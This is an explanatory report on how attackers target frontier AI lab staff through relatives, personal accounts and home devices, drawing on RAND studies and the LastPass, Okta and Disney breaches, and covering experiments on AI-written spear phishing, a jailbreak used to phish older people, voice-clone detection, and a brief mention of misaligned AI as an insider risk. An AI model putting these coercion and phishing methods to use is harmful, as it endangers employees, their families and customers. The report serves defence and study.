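# Attacks on frontier AI lab staff through family, personal accounts and home devices

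## Who has access, and how private life becomes a way in

Attackers can reach a company's systems or secrets through the private lives of its staff, using a home computer, a personal email account, a relative or a romantic relationship. Spies and criminals have used these methods against governments, banks and technology firms for decades. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), are a newer target. A lab can monitor and lock the laptops it issues and the networks it runs, but it has little control over an employee's family computer or relatives. An attacker who cannot get past the company's defences may find the family computer or a relative easier to reach. How serious the threat is depends on what the labs hold and how many people have access to it.

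### What a thief would want

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. A lab produces them by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, attributed the appeal of stealing weights largely to cost, because a thief pays to run the model but not to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

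Theft also removes the lab's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the RAND study's lead author, Nevo said that a lab can watch for misuse while customers use the model through its own service, but not once someone else runs a copy. Whoever has the copy can also train it further to remove the refusals the lab built in. Nevo granted that a stolen model soon falls behind the newest ones and becomes less valuable commercially, but a model that can help someone do something terrible stays dangerous even after better ones appear.

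Training infrastructure is the set of computers, code and accounts that a lab uses to train a model and store its weights. It is valuable to a thief mainly because it gives access to everything else. In 2024, Nevo called the software and hardware behind machine learning "shockingly insecure" and blamed the speed of the industry, saying that firms rushed products to market, built them on sprawling collections of other people's code, and seldom audited the low-level software on their chips.

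Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better model design, a cheaper training method or a way to make a model run faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen insight is not a working model, and a thief without chips, data and engineers could do little with it except sell it. A rival who has all three can use it to improve the next model and every later one. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before publication could have made every model they trained afterwards far more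 usable.

Stealing a frontier model's weights means copying terabytes of data off the lab's machines, and the lab can limit and watch for transfers that large. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and participants in the 2026 study said that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An attacker can therefore steal insights from someone's home without ever touching the lab's machines.

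### Who can reach it

Researchers have the insights in their heads, notes and code. Most of them don't need to read the weights to work with models, so a lab can give them an interface that runs a model but does not let them copy it. Infrastructure engineers keep the training machines and storage running, so their logins may give direct access to the weights. Security administrators control other people's access, and in some set-ups they could both grant access and alter the record of who used it. Executives know the plans and results of many teams, and staff who might refuse a colleague's request are more likely to agree to theirs. IT staff and outside contractors support these groups, and some need part of the same access to do their jobs.

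Nevo used a calculation to argue that few people should be able to read a model's full weights. Suppose a lab lets 50 employees read them and is 98 per cent sure that each one will not leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With ten employees, it falls to 18 per cent.

The 98 per cent figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in 50 people, given what the weights are worth and what someone might offer or threaten. Assuming independence also understates the lab's risk, because attackers look for employees with debts or frightened parents rather than picking at random. The calculation covers only people who knowingly leak, so it leaves out loyal engineers whose compromised home computers could give an attacker a way in.

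An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether willingly, under pressure or unknowingly. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider risk, which also covers harm that people do with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly".

### Five routes from private life

Personal accounts are the easiest to reach. Employers don't monitor an employee's own email, cloud storage and messaging apps, which may hold old passwords, drafts of work or embarrassing private information.

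Personal computers, phones and other home electronics often lack the protections of a managed device, which the employer configures, monitors and can lock. Attackers can also use them to spy on a managed device beside them. RAND cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers used a nearby phone's microphone to work out passwords from the sound of typing. An attacker who took over an employee's personal phone might therefore learn something typed on a secure work computer. RAND added that capable attackers may enter the home in person, as a cleaner, a plumber or a guest.

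Attackers can use a relative's accounts or finances to reach an employee. The employee is more likely to trust a message from a sister's real email account than one from a stranger, which makes her account useful for spear phishing, the use of facts about a person to write a deceptive message for them. A bribe can also be paid into a father's bank account so that it doesn't appear in the employee's own. The relative may not know they are being used.

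Attackers can also use a relative as leverage to make an employee comply. Debts and secrets work in the same way, but a threat to someone else is harder to ignore, and an employee who would risk their own safety may not risk a parent's. RAND's study noted that attackers can apply leverage to a target's friends and family, and cited accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

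The last route is a relationship that an attacker starts to gain access, such as a romance, a friendship, a job offer or a research collaboration. The attacker does not have to reveal their employer or real aim. RAND thought this made recruitment easier and safer than most people imagine for the attacker, who can tell a story that fits the target's beliefs. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a small favour would help slow it down.

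These routes differ in how much the employee knows about the attack, so they require different kinds of protection. A secure login can help protect an engineer who doesn't know an attacker is watching, but not one who logs in under threat, because the login is genuine. An employee under threat needs someone they can tell about it, and a system that doesn't let one person hand over the weights alone.

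Attackers can also combine routes. Suppose an infrastructure engineer, Mara, has a brother who uses the same old password everywhere. An attacker takes over his email account and uses it to send her an attachment about a family matter they have been discussing. She opens it on the computer she shares with her children, which she once used to check a work system during a holiday. The attacker now controls that computer and waits for her to log in to work from it again. Neither Mara nor her brother has knowingly helped the attacker, and when she does log in, the lab's records show an engineer using a system she is entitled to use.

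### RAND's scale of attackers

Some attackers are more likely than others to go to such trouble. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then estimated how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with each of 38 techniques, which it calls "attack vectors". The table shows the five levels and RAND's scores for the techniques closest to private life. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent.

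| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Social engineering | Devices away from the office | Bribery; extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with some security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | 3 | 1 | 1; 1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 4 | 1 | 1; 1 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | 5 | 3 | 4; 4 |
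| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people of varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | 5 | 4 | 4; 4 |
| OC5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5; 5 |

RAND's OC3 category groups crime syndicates with insiders such as disgruntled researchers because defending against either costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher has nothing close to $1 million or ten helpers, but starts with access that a syndicate lacks. At the upper levels, RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of larger operations that they care about most. A lab could therefore face an OC4 operation, with a hundred people working for a year, without being any state's first priority.

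Social engineering, which means gaining access by deceiving or manipulating a person, is within reach of every attacker on the scale, and even an amateur has a roughly even chance of success. The score for bribery and extortion jumps from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, and no other technique in the study rises three points in a single step. This seems slightly at odds with RAND's observation that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten violence. The most likely explanation is that a threat is much easier to make than to turn into stolen weights. The scores count an attempt as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and they also account for whether the attacker would be willing to carry it out.

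The percentages also assume a victim with the ordinary defences of an average technology company, and a frontier lab should do better than that. RAND described the attacker in two ways, once as an arbitrary member of the level and once as the member best able to carry out the technique. If the second description applies, a typical attacker would do worse than the percentages in the table.

RAND's scores draw on expert judgment. It interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security; six government specialists in national security; six people from the security industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs; and two specialists in insider threats. They commented on draft scores, mostly for a minority of the techniques, and RAND adjusted the scores towards what it called a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND listed a technique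 if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that never became public. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on the feasibility of human intelligence, which means working through people. They did come to agree that insiders of all kinds were a serious danger.

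### What the 2026 study adds

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues updated the 2024 study's framework by applying it to algorithmic insights. They kept the five levels of attacker and counted 44 attack vectors, describing 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones include coaxing insights out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and the knowledge that former employees take with them. Seduction, which the earlier list did not count separately, also has its own entry.

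The evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten by working through the material separately. Each participant answered yes or no to whether a given technique was feasible for a given level of attacker, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. They then compared attackers' capabilities with what each set of defences could stop, and used the gaps to adjust their recommended security levels.

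Participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This is a shift in emphasis from the earlier study, in which experts disagreed about how feasible such methods were for stealing weights. Here the target was knowledge that people carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain the finding by pointing to employees who let things slip in casual talk, at conferences and on social occasions. Coercion and romance belong to the same category, but the study does not rank them within it. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers how to divide up sensitive information and does not include the scores for extortion and seduction.

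The study describes how each method of exploiting private life works. Extortion can involve threats of physical, legal or financial harm, and in the most severe cases attackers threaten family members. Attackers often create their own leverage by persuading someone to do a small forbidden favour, then revealing how serious it was and threatening to report it unless the person continues. On seduction, the study notes that people linked to foreign intelligence services have sought long romantic relationships to get continuing access to someone with secrets. It argues that AI researchers are exposed to this because the frontier community is small and meets at the same conferences and social events.

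The paper describes home offices mainly as a physical security risk, since they may lack the protection of a corporate building and laptops with research code travel between the two. People who work apart also can't easily ask a colleague in person whether they really sent an email. Researchers may keep copies of code, notebooks and documents on personal devices, and according to the paper, unpatched software is likely to be more common where people work from home on their own machines. The paper treats the microphones and cameras in phones, headsets and wearables as a separate risk, because a device that overhears a discussion of research can capture an insight without anyone stealing a file. The recommended defences begin to affect private life at the higher levels, with a ban on personal devices for AI research at the third and a duty to report certain relationships at the fourth.

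All of this is expert judgement, and neither study counts incidents. The two cases RAND cited under extortion concern Ukrainian officers and Chinese exiles, and the 2026 study adds none from an AI lab. Three of its 20 participants specialised in human-intelligence attacks. Participants' careers also seem to have influenced their judgements. Those from the intelligence world mostly called costly physical protections such as soundproofed rooms essential, while some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

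A count of known incidents would be too low. Many of the national security experts in RAND's 2024 study said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A coerced employee also has strong reasons to keep quiet, and the employer may too. The cases that did become public, through court files, official inquiries and company disclosures, come mostly from outside AI.

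## LastPass, 2022: an engineer's home computer

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords and private notes in an encrypted file called a vault. In August 2022 an attacker broke into a LastPass engineer's home computer, then used the keys in the engineer's work vault to copy the backups of customers' vaults. The engineer had installed a media-streaming program at home and had not updated it. As far as anyone has established, nobody bribed or threatened the engineer.

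The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined LastPass's British company. It relies heavily on the company's letters to the regulator and fills several gaps in the incident reports LastPass had already published.

### From stolen code to stolen backups

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in cloud storage rented from Amazon. An attacker needed three keys to copy and read that database, and LastPass did not keep them together.

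| Key | Purpose | Where LastPass kept it | How the attacker got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Encrypted the backups | In its source code, in encrypted form | Copied along with the code |
| Decryption key | Unlocked the storage key | In the work vaults of four senior engineers | Exported from one engineer's vault |
| Access key | Opened the Amazon storage | Outside the source code | Exported from the same vault |

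The intruder stole source code first. On 11 August 2022 LastPass received an automatic alert about attempts to run commands that an employee's account had no permission to use. Investigators traced the activity to a software developer's company laptop. The intruder had used it to get into the systems where LastPass writes and tests its software, and had copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code. These held no customer data, but they contained some passwords in plain text and the encrypted storage key. LastPass never found out how the intruder got into the laptop. According to its incident report, which The Stack quotes, the intruder had covered their tracks and a scheduled system upgrade had overwritten the logs.

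LastPass believed the storage key was still safe because only four engineers had the key that unlocked it. The attacker targeted one of the four. According to LastPass, as quoted by Computer Weekly, the attacker chose this route because of the security controls around the company's own data centres. LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (2023) that the attacker had used information from the code theft to identify targets.

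On 12 August, the day after the alert, the attacker got into the engineer's personal desktop computer through a known flaw in the streaming program Plex. Plex had fixed the flaw in May 2020, but DP Tribune quoted the company as saying that the engineer never installed the update, and that the fix was by then about 75 versions old. The attacker installed a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and captured the master password to the engineer's vault.

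Meanwhile, LastPass was responding to the code theft, and between 16 and 18 August it replaced the access keys to its Amazon storage as a precaution. On 20 August the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's work vault, which included an access key and the decryption key. The ICO, citing Amazon's logs, reports that the attacker copied data between 19 August and 22 September. Alberta OIPC (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator, gives a shorter period, 8 to 22 September. By either account, the copying was under way on 15 September, when Toubba told customers that the August incident had not involved any access to their data. His statement was true of the code theft, the only intrusion LastPass then knew about.

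The next alerts came on 15 and 22 October, when the attacker tried to use the stolen credentials for something they were not normally used for. LastPass had recently separated from its sister company GoTo, and such alerts still went to a mailing list of GoTo staff and one LastPass director. Nobody was sure whose job it was to respond, and LastPass's security team did not hear of the alerts until 2 November. The delay was embarrassing but probably did not change the outcome, since the attacker had taken the backups by late September.

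LastPass's earlier decision to delay replacing the storage key mattered more. It replaced the key only as part of rebuilding its development systems, which took six weeks. If it had replaced the key in the first few days and re-encrypted the backups with the new one, the attacker's copy of the old key would have been useless. It waited because it trusted the separation between the keys, but that separation depended on the security of four people's home computers.

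### Why the second login step failed

LastPass used multi-factor login, which required a short-lived code from an app as a second proof of identity, in addition to the master password. A thief who has only the password should not be able to log in.

Many services let people mark a computer as trusted so that they don't have to type a code at every login. The service then leaves a cookie on that computer, a small file that the browser sends back on later visits, and stops asking for the code. The attacker copied the engineer's trusted-device cookie and used it with the captured password. LastPass's systems treated the login as coming from a trusted computer and accepted it without asking for a code.

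Other services that trust a browser after login have the same weakness. A password and a code can establish who is logging in, but after that the service relies on something stored on the machine. Someone who controls the machine can copy it, or read whatever the user opens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned employers about this in October 2021. It also said that when staff open work data in a browser on their own devices, the employer can have no confidence in how secure those devices are.

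A phishing-resistant login, which uses a hardware key or passkey that works only on the genuine site, would have made the attack harder. The secret never leaves the key, so a keylogger can't record it. But the login still leaves a cookie or token on the computer, which malware can steal. An employer gets more protection by refusing access from any machine it doesn't manage, and by making logins expire quickly or work only on the device where they began.

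LastPass had applied this principle to its internal network. Employees could reach it remotely only from a company laptop, over an encrypted connection and with a second login step. But the vaults, which held the keys to customers' data, were a web service that staff could open from any computer.

When LastPass first described the attack publicly, the security researcher Palant (2023) objected that the company's account made the breach sound like the employee's fault, and asked what policy had let anyone reach such critical material from a home computer. The ICO took a similar view, finding that LastPass remained responsible for letting the engineer open the vault on an unmanaged machine, regardless of what else was installed on it.

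A managed device does not guarantee security either. The developer's laptop in the code theft belonged to the company and ran its monitoring software, which the intruder tampered with. TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer* quotes LastPass's statement that the intruder was able to "tailgate" the developer, getting in after the developer had logged in properly. The ICO accepted that company devices would not have ruled out the second intrusion, but concluded that they would have made it much less likely. That seems right, because a managed computer would not normally have had a two-year-old copy of Plex on it.

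### One password for home and work

LastPass gave its employees a work vault and a free personal one. Many linked the two, so a single master password opened both. The company encouraged this, and from May 2019 it also promoted the feature to its business customers.

Linking the vaults gave the keylogger more chances to capture the password protecting the company's keys, because the engineer also typed it every time they opened their personal vault. With separate passwords, the attacker would have had to stay hidden until the engineer opened the work vault. The ICO treated separate passwords as an extra layer of protection and did not claim that they would have stopped the theft. The engineer did use that computer for the work vault, so a patient attacker would probably have succeeded eventually. Even so, a few weeks' delay could have been useful while LastPass was replacing its keys.

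The attack also shows the limits of Sella Nevo's advice to keep the number of people with access small. Only four people at LastPass had the decryption key, but each could unlock the storage key alone, so the attacker needed to compromise only one of them. If using the key had required approval from two engineers, the attacker would have had to compromise a second engineer's home computer.

### What the thief took, and the money that followed

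The stolen database covered 1,631,410 customers in the UK alone. The attacker got all their email addresses and the IP addresses of their devices, as well as about 248,000 telephone numbers, 160,000 names and 118,000 postal addresses. The attacker also copied the vaults of 1,216,107 UK customers. The passwords and notes in the vaults were still encrypted, but the addresses of saved websites were not, so anyone reading the files could see where a person banked or shopped.

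LastPass does not store its customers' master passwords, so the attacker couldn't steal them from the company. But a thief with a copy of a vault can guess passwords as often as they like, because no LastPass system can block them after too many attempts. How long it takes to find the right one depends on the password and on the iterations setting, which is the number of times the software scrambles the password before using it as a key. More iterations make each guess slower. The default in 2022 was 100,100, though some long-standing customers had far fewer. It is now 600,000.

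In 2023 the security researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan concluded that thieves were cracking the stolen vaults, after working with dozens of people who had lost cryptocurrency, often six-figure sums. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site that covers cybercrime, none of these victims showed the usual signs of cryptocurrency theft, such as a hijacked email or phone account. All had at some point kept their "seed phrase", the string of words that gives control of a cryptocurrency wallet, in LastPass's secure notes. Many had simple master passwords and were among the company's oldest customers.

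US investigators reached a similar conclusion about a much larger theft. In January 2024 thieves stole $150 million in cryptocurrency from a person whom an independent investigator identified as a co-founder of the payments company Ripple. In March 2025 federal prosecutors applied to seize the part of the money that agents had traced, which was worth $23.6 million according to *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches* (Paganini, 2025). A Secret Service agent wrote in the court filing that investigators had probable cause to believe the thieves had used a password from the victim's online password manager. The agent attributed the theft to the people who had attacked the password manager. Losses may have continued after the January theft. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports an investigator's finding that thieves took $12.38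 million from LastPass users on two days in December 2024.

LastPass disputes the connection. It told KrebsOnSecurity that law enforcement had shown it no conclusive evidence linking a cryptocurrency theft to the breach. Eight months after the American filing, the ICO also said it had seen no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault, and it found no material damage to customers.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the ICO was investigating LastPass's handling of UK customers' data, while the American agents were tracing stolen money. Probable cause is enough to justify a seizure, but it falls well short of proof at trial. Still, the stolen vaults are the most likely explanation for the thefts, because so many victims had kept their seed phrases in LastPass and had no other sign of a break-in. It is not known who stole the vaults. In March 2023 Toubba wrote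 that LastPass had received no demands and did not know the attacker's identity or motive, and the ICO noted that more than one attacker might have been involved.

### The fine and the repairs

In November 2025 the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half of the £2,696,745 it first proposed. It faulted LastPass for letting staff open work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to personal ones. It rated the breach of the law as low in seriousness, mainly because the vaults had stayed encrypted, and gave LastPass credit for its later improvements. When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) urged other organisations to cover such risks explicitly in their security policies and to restrict access where they find them.

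The repairs took more than two years. LastPass helped the engineer secure their home network and replaced the credentials the engineer could use. It banned linked vaults in May 2023. It later gave all employees physical login keys and company phones, and prohibited work on personal devices without specific approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI research. LastPass issued the last phones in December 2024, and the ICO counted the company as in breach until then. Toubba called the response a "multi-year, multi-million-dollar investment" in a September 2026 interview (Alspach, 2026, *LastPass Has 'Cleared A Lot Of Hurdles,' Strong AI Growth Ahead*).

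### Okta, 2023: a password that followed an employee home

Okta runs login systems for other businesses, and its support staff handle files that customers send in when something goes wrong. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, explained that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on an Okta laptop. The username and password of an account with access to the support system had been saved to that Google account, where Okta could no longer protect them.

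Okta thinks the attacker most likely got them by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device, but it has not established which. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023 the attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Some were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which, like the cookie in the LastPass case, show a service that the user has already logged in. The attacker used the tokens to take over sessions at five customers. According to The Record, Okta later found that the attacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system.

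Okta's customers noticed the attack before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta at first suspected that 1Password had fallen for a phishing message or malware. The security firm BeyondTrust alerted Okta three days later. Okta searched its logs for people opening support cases, but the attacker had gone directly to a separate list of files, which created a different kind of log entry. Investigators found the downloads only after BeyondTrust gave them an IP address that the attacker had used.

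Okta has since turned on a browser setting that stops staff from signing in to the browser on a work laptop with a personal Google profile. This setting would have kept the password off the personal account. Okta also disabled the compromised account and improved its monitoring of the support system. It gave customers an option to make their administrators log in again if their network changes, which makes a stolen token harder to use from somewhere else.

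### Disney, 2024: malware in a free AI tool

The Disney breach began when an employee installed a free program, supposedly an AI image generator, on a personal computer. Many people in AI might download a program like this. According to the US Justice Department, a Californian man had put it online with malware hidden inside. The malware gave him access to the computer and to an account where the employee stored personal and work passwords. In May 2025, he agreed to plead guilty to hacking charges.

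He used them to enter Disney's workspace on Slack, a messaging service for companies, and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data. Posing as a Russian activist group, he then threatened the employee. When he got no answer, he published the Slack data along with the employee's bank and medical details. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 44 million messages were exposed.

The Journal also reported that the employee had not turned on two-factor authentication for the password manager, and that the hacker had obtained the cookies that kept the employee logged in to Slack. The lack of two-factor authentication made the theft easier, but the hacker might have reached Slack anyway with those cookies. Disney would have had a better chance of stopping him if it had allowed only managed devices to open its Slack workspace.

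Disney's best-known response was to announce that most of the company would stop using Slack. That reduced its reliance on one service but did not address how the hacker got in. An attacker can also read Slack's replacement if employees can open it from an infected home computer.

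## AI-written phishing and cloned voices: what the experiments and real campaigns show

An attacker who can't find a flaw like the one in the LastPass engineer's copy of Plex has to get someone to make a mistake. The usual method is phishing, sending a deceptive message to get someone to open a harmful file, follow a link or give away a password. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to the target, generally works better than mass mailing, but it used to take time because a person had to research each target and write the message. Language models can now do both. RAND already gave amateurs a roughly even chance of succeeding at social engineering, and automation lets them try it on many more people, including employees' relatives.

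### An automated attack on 101 volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, late 2024) describes the first full test of AI-written phishing on people. The researchers built a tool that researched each person, wrote them an email, sent it and recorded whether they clicked on the link. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched public web pages and compiled a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email.

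The 101 volunteers were students and other people with university ties, who took part in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, because a warning about phishing would have made them suspicious, and divided them at random into four groups of about 25. In the group that received a generic scam email, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent both for emails written by human experts and for those the tool wrote without help. It was 56 per cent when a person could correct the tool's emails before they were sent.

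The equal scores do not quite show that the AI was as good as the experts, because their tasks differed. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, about research openings that would suit almost any student, while the tool wrote each person an email about their own work. About 40 per cent of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the experts' group. An expert who had spent half an hour on each target might have beaten the tool. The groups were also so small that the rates are imprecise. With 25 people, a result of 54 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 35 to 70 per cent. Even so, the gap between the tailored emails and the generic one is too wide to be chance. The true rates may also be higher than the measured ones, because only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked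 or claimed their reward within a week, and some of the others may never have opened the email.

The tool's background research was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of the people it looked up. For another 8 per cent it found the right person but little information, and for 4 per cent it described someone else. The volunteers had given their university and field when they signed up, which helped the tool distinguish them from other people with the same name. An attacker targeting a lab's researchers would often know these details too, because many researchers publish under their own names. Relatives with no public career would probably be harder to research.

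Each automated email cost about four cents. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they spent an average of 34 minutes per person. At that rate, an attacker writing to 2,000 people (a few hundred lab employees and several relatives of each) would need more than 1,100 hours, or over six months of full-time work for one person. The tool could do it for $80, although Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building such a tool at about $16,000. A state agency with a hundred people on an operation could already do this by hand. The savings matter more to small criminal groups, and to anyone who wants to target whole families instead of a few employees.

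### From a click to a break-in

Heiding and colleagues did not measure what happens after a click. An attacker usually gains little from a click unless the person also types a password into a fake page or runs a file. To estimate criminals' profits, the researchers used figures from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a sale. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails and got 54 clicks would get about one paying victim. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for break-ins at an AI lab. It would depend heavily on the device, because a link that does nothing on an up-to-date managed laptop might be enough to infect an old family computer.

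It is also hard to know how well the results apply to lab staff. Engineers at a frontier lab have usually had security training, and their employer filters their work email. But 28 per cent of the volunteers worked or studied in technology and computer science, and AI researchers do receive invitations to collaborate on research, including at personal addresses, where the employer's filters don't apply.

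Heiding and colleagues used models that are now two years old, and thought 71 per cent of their AI-written emails needed no changes, compared with a quarter of a set from 2023. Newer models would write better emails, but that may not raise the click rate by much, because what the message is about seems to matter more. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on mock phishing campaigns, summarises a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent mock phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. A message that threatened their course registration got clicks from 37.3 per cent, while the average across all eight versions was 13.3 per cent. Another study in the same summary found that about 62,000 employees of a British public body clicked more often when an email appealed to authority or urgency. People wrote the emails in both studies without AI. An attacker gains more from using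 AI to find out, with little effort, what each person is likely to care about than from using it to improve the writing.

Few researchers have repeated the click experiment with newer models, partly because deceiving people with information about their own lives raises ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided these problems by having people rate AI-written emails instead of sending the emails to real targets. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks because people read an email more carefully when asked to judge it.

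### The Reuters test on older people

An attacker trying to reach an employee through a parent has to deceive an older person who has no company security team to ask. In 2025 Reuters worked with Heiding to test AI-written phishing on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Journalists used chatbots to write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most convincing (Reuters, 2025). These were general offers and appeals, with none of the detailed research behind the 2024 emails.

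Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that about 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked a link in a phishing email. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and 12 of the 268 emails succeeded. They describe the 12 people as "compromised", but the server recorded only that they had opened a link. One of them, a retired doctor of 85, could not explain why he had clicked. He had recently given his card details to a real scammer, and his money was saved only because his bank intervened.

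The rate per email was about 4.5 per cent. Proofpoint, which sells email security, told Reuters that 5.8 per cent of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 had fooled the recipient. The comparison is rough, because this is a vendor's figure and the emails were different, but it gives no reason to think that older people were easier to deceive than office workers. The 4.5 per cent may be too high because the journalists picked the most persuasive emails, or too low because the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days, which may have put them on guard.

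Relatives are a weakness mainly because an employee has several and the employer protects none. The Canadian bank BMO told Reuters that it blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to staff each month. A parent has only the filter that comes with a personal email account. If an attacker wrote to five relatives, and each had an 11 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one would click is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44 per cent. Emails tailored to each relative would presumably do better. As with the students, a click would only be a start, because the attacker would still have to get from the relative's account or computer to the employee.

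### Can people hear that a voice is artificial?

Attackers can also phone their targets using voice-cloning software, which takes a recording of someone's voice and produces new sentences that sound like them. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service and played clips averaging about five seconds to two groups of listeners.

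The first group, of 304 people, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they thought it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. The second group, of 300, knew that some of the voices were artificial and had to say which. They recognised 61 per cent of the clones and mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

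Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. Their 50 listeners thought 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real recordings were human. When the researchers repeated the test with some more obviously artificial voices mixed in, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. They had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise as human.

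The largest experiment, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), gives a more encouraging figure for detecting fakes. Across 35,532 judgements, 1,768 players of an online listening game recognised 71 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game. But they accepted only 64 per cent of the genuine recordings, down from 73 per cent, and Müller and Choong concluded that people had become more suspicious of all recorded speech. The 138 speech systems in the game included many older ones, and players recognised only 61 per cent of the fakes made with commercial products, which a scammer can easily buy.

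| Experiment | Listeners | Artificial voices recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | 1,768 | 61% | 64% |

Guessing at random would give a score of 50 per cent in both columns. Lavan's listeners scored lower than that on clones because they tended to assume that a voice was human.

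Practice makes people only a little better at spotting fake voices. Müller and Choong's players learned after every clip whether they had been right, and accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent among those who played more than 15. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed listeners' brain activity but did not make them better at telling real voices from fake ones. Detection software was about 95 per cent accurate in Müller and Choong's game, but detectors often fail on speech from systems they weren't trained on, and few people run one during a phone call.

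### When the caller sounds like a relative

These listeners were judging strangers. People know their relatives' voices far better, and there is some evidence that they notice a poor copy. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, asked 47 people to rate clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones as less trustworthy than real recordings or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online personality whom the listeners followed. Many recognised the voice but said it was slightly off. Kuch and colleagues warn that close relatives' voices may have a different effect. The stiff animated face probably also made listeners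 more critical.

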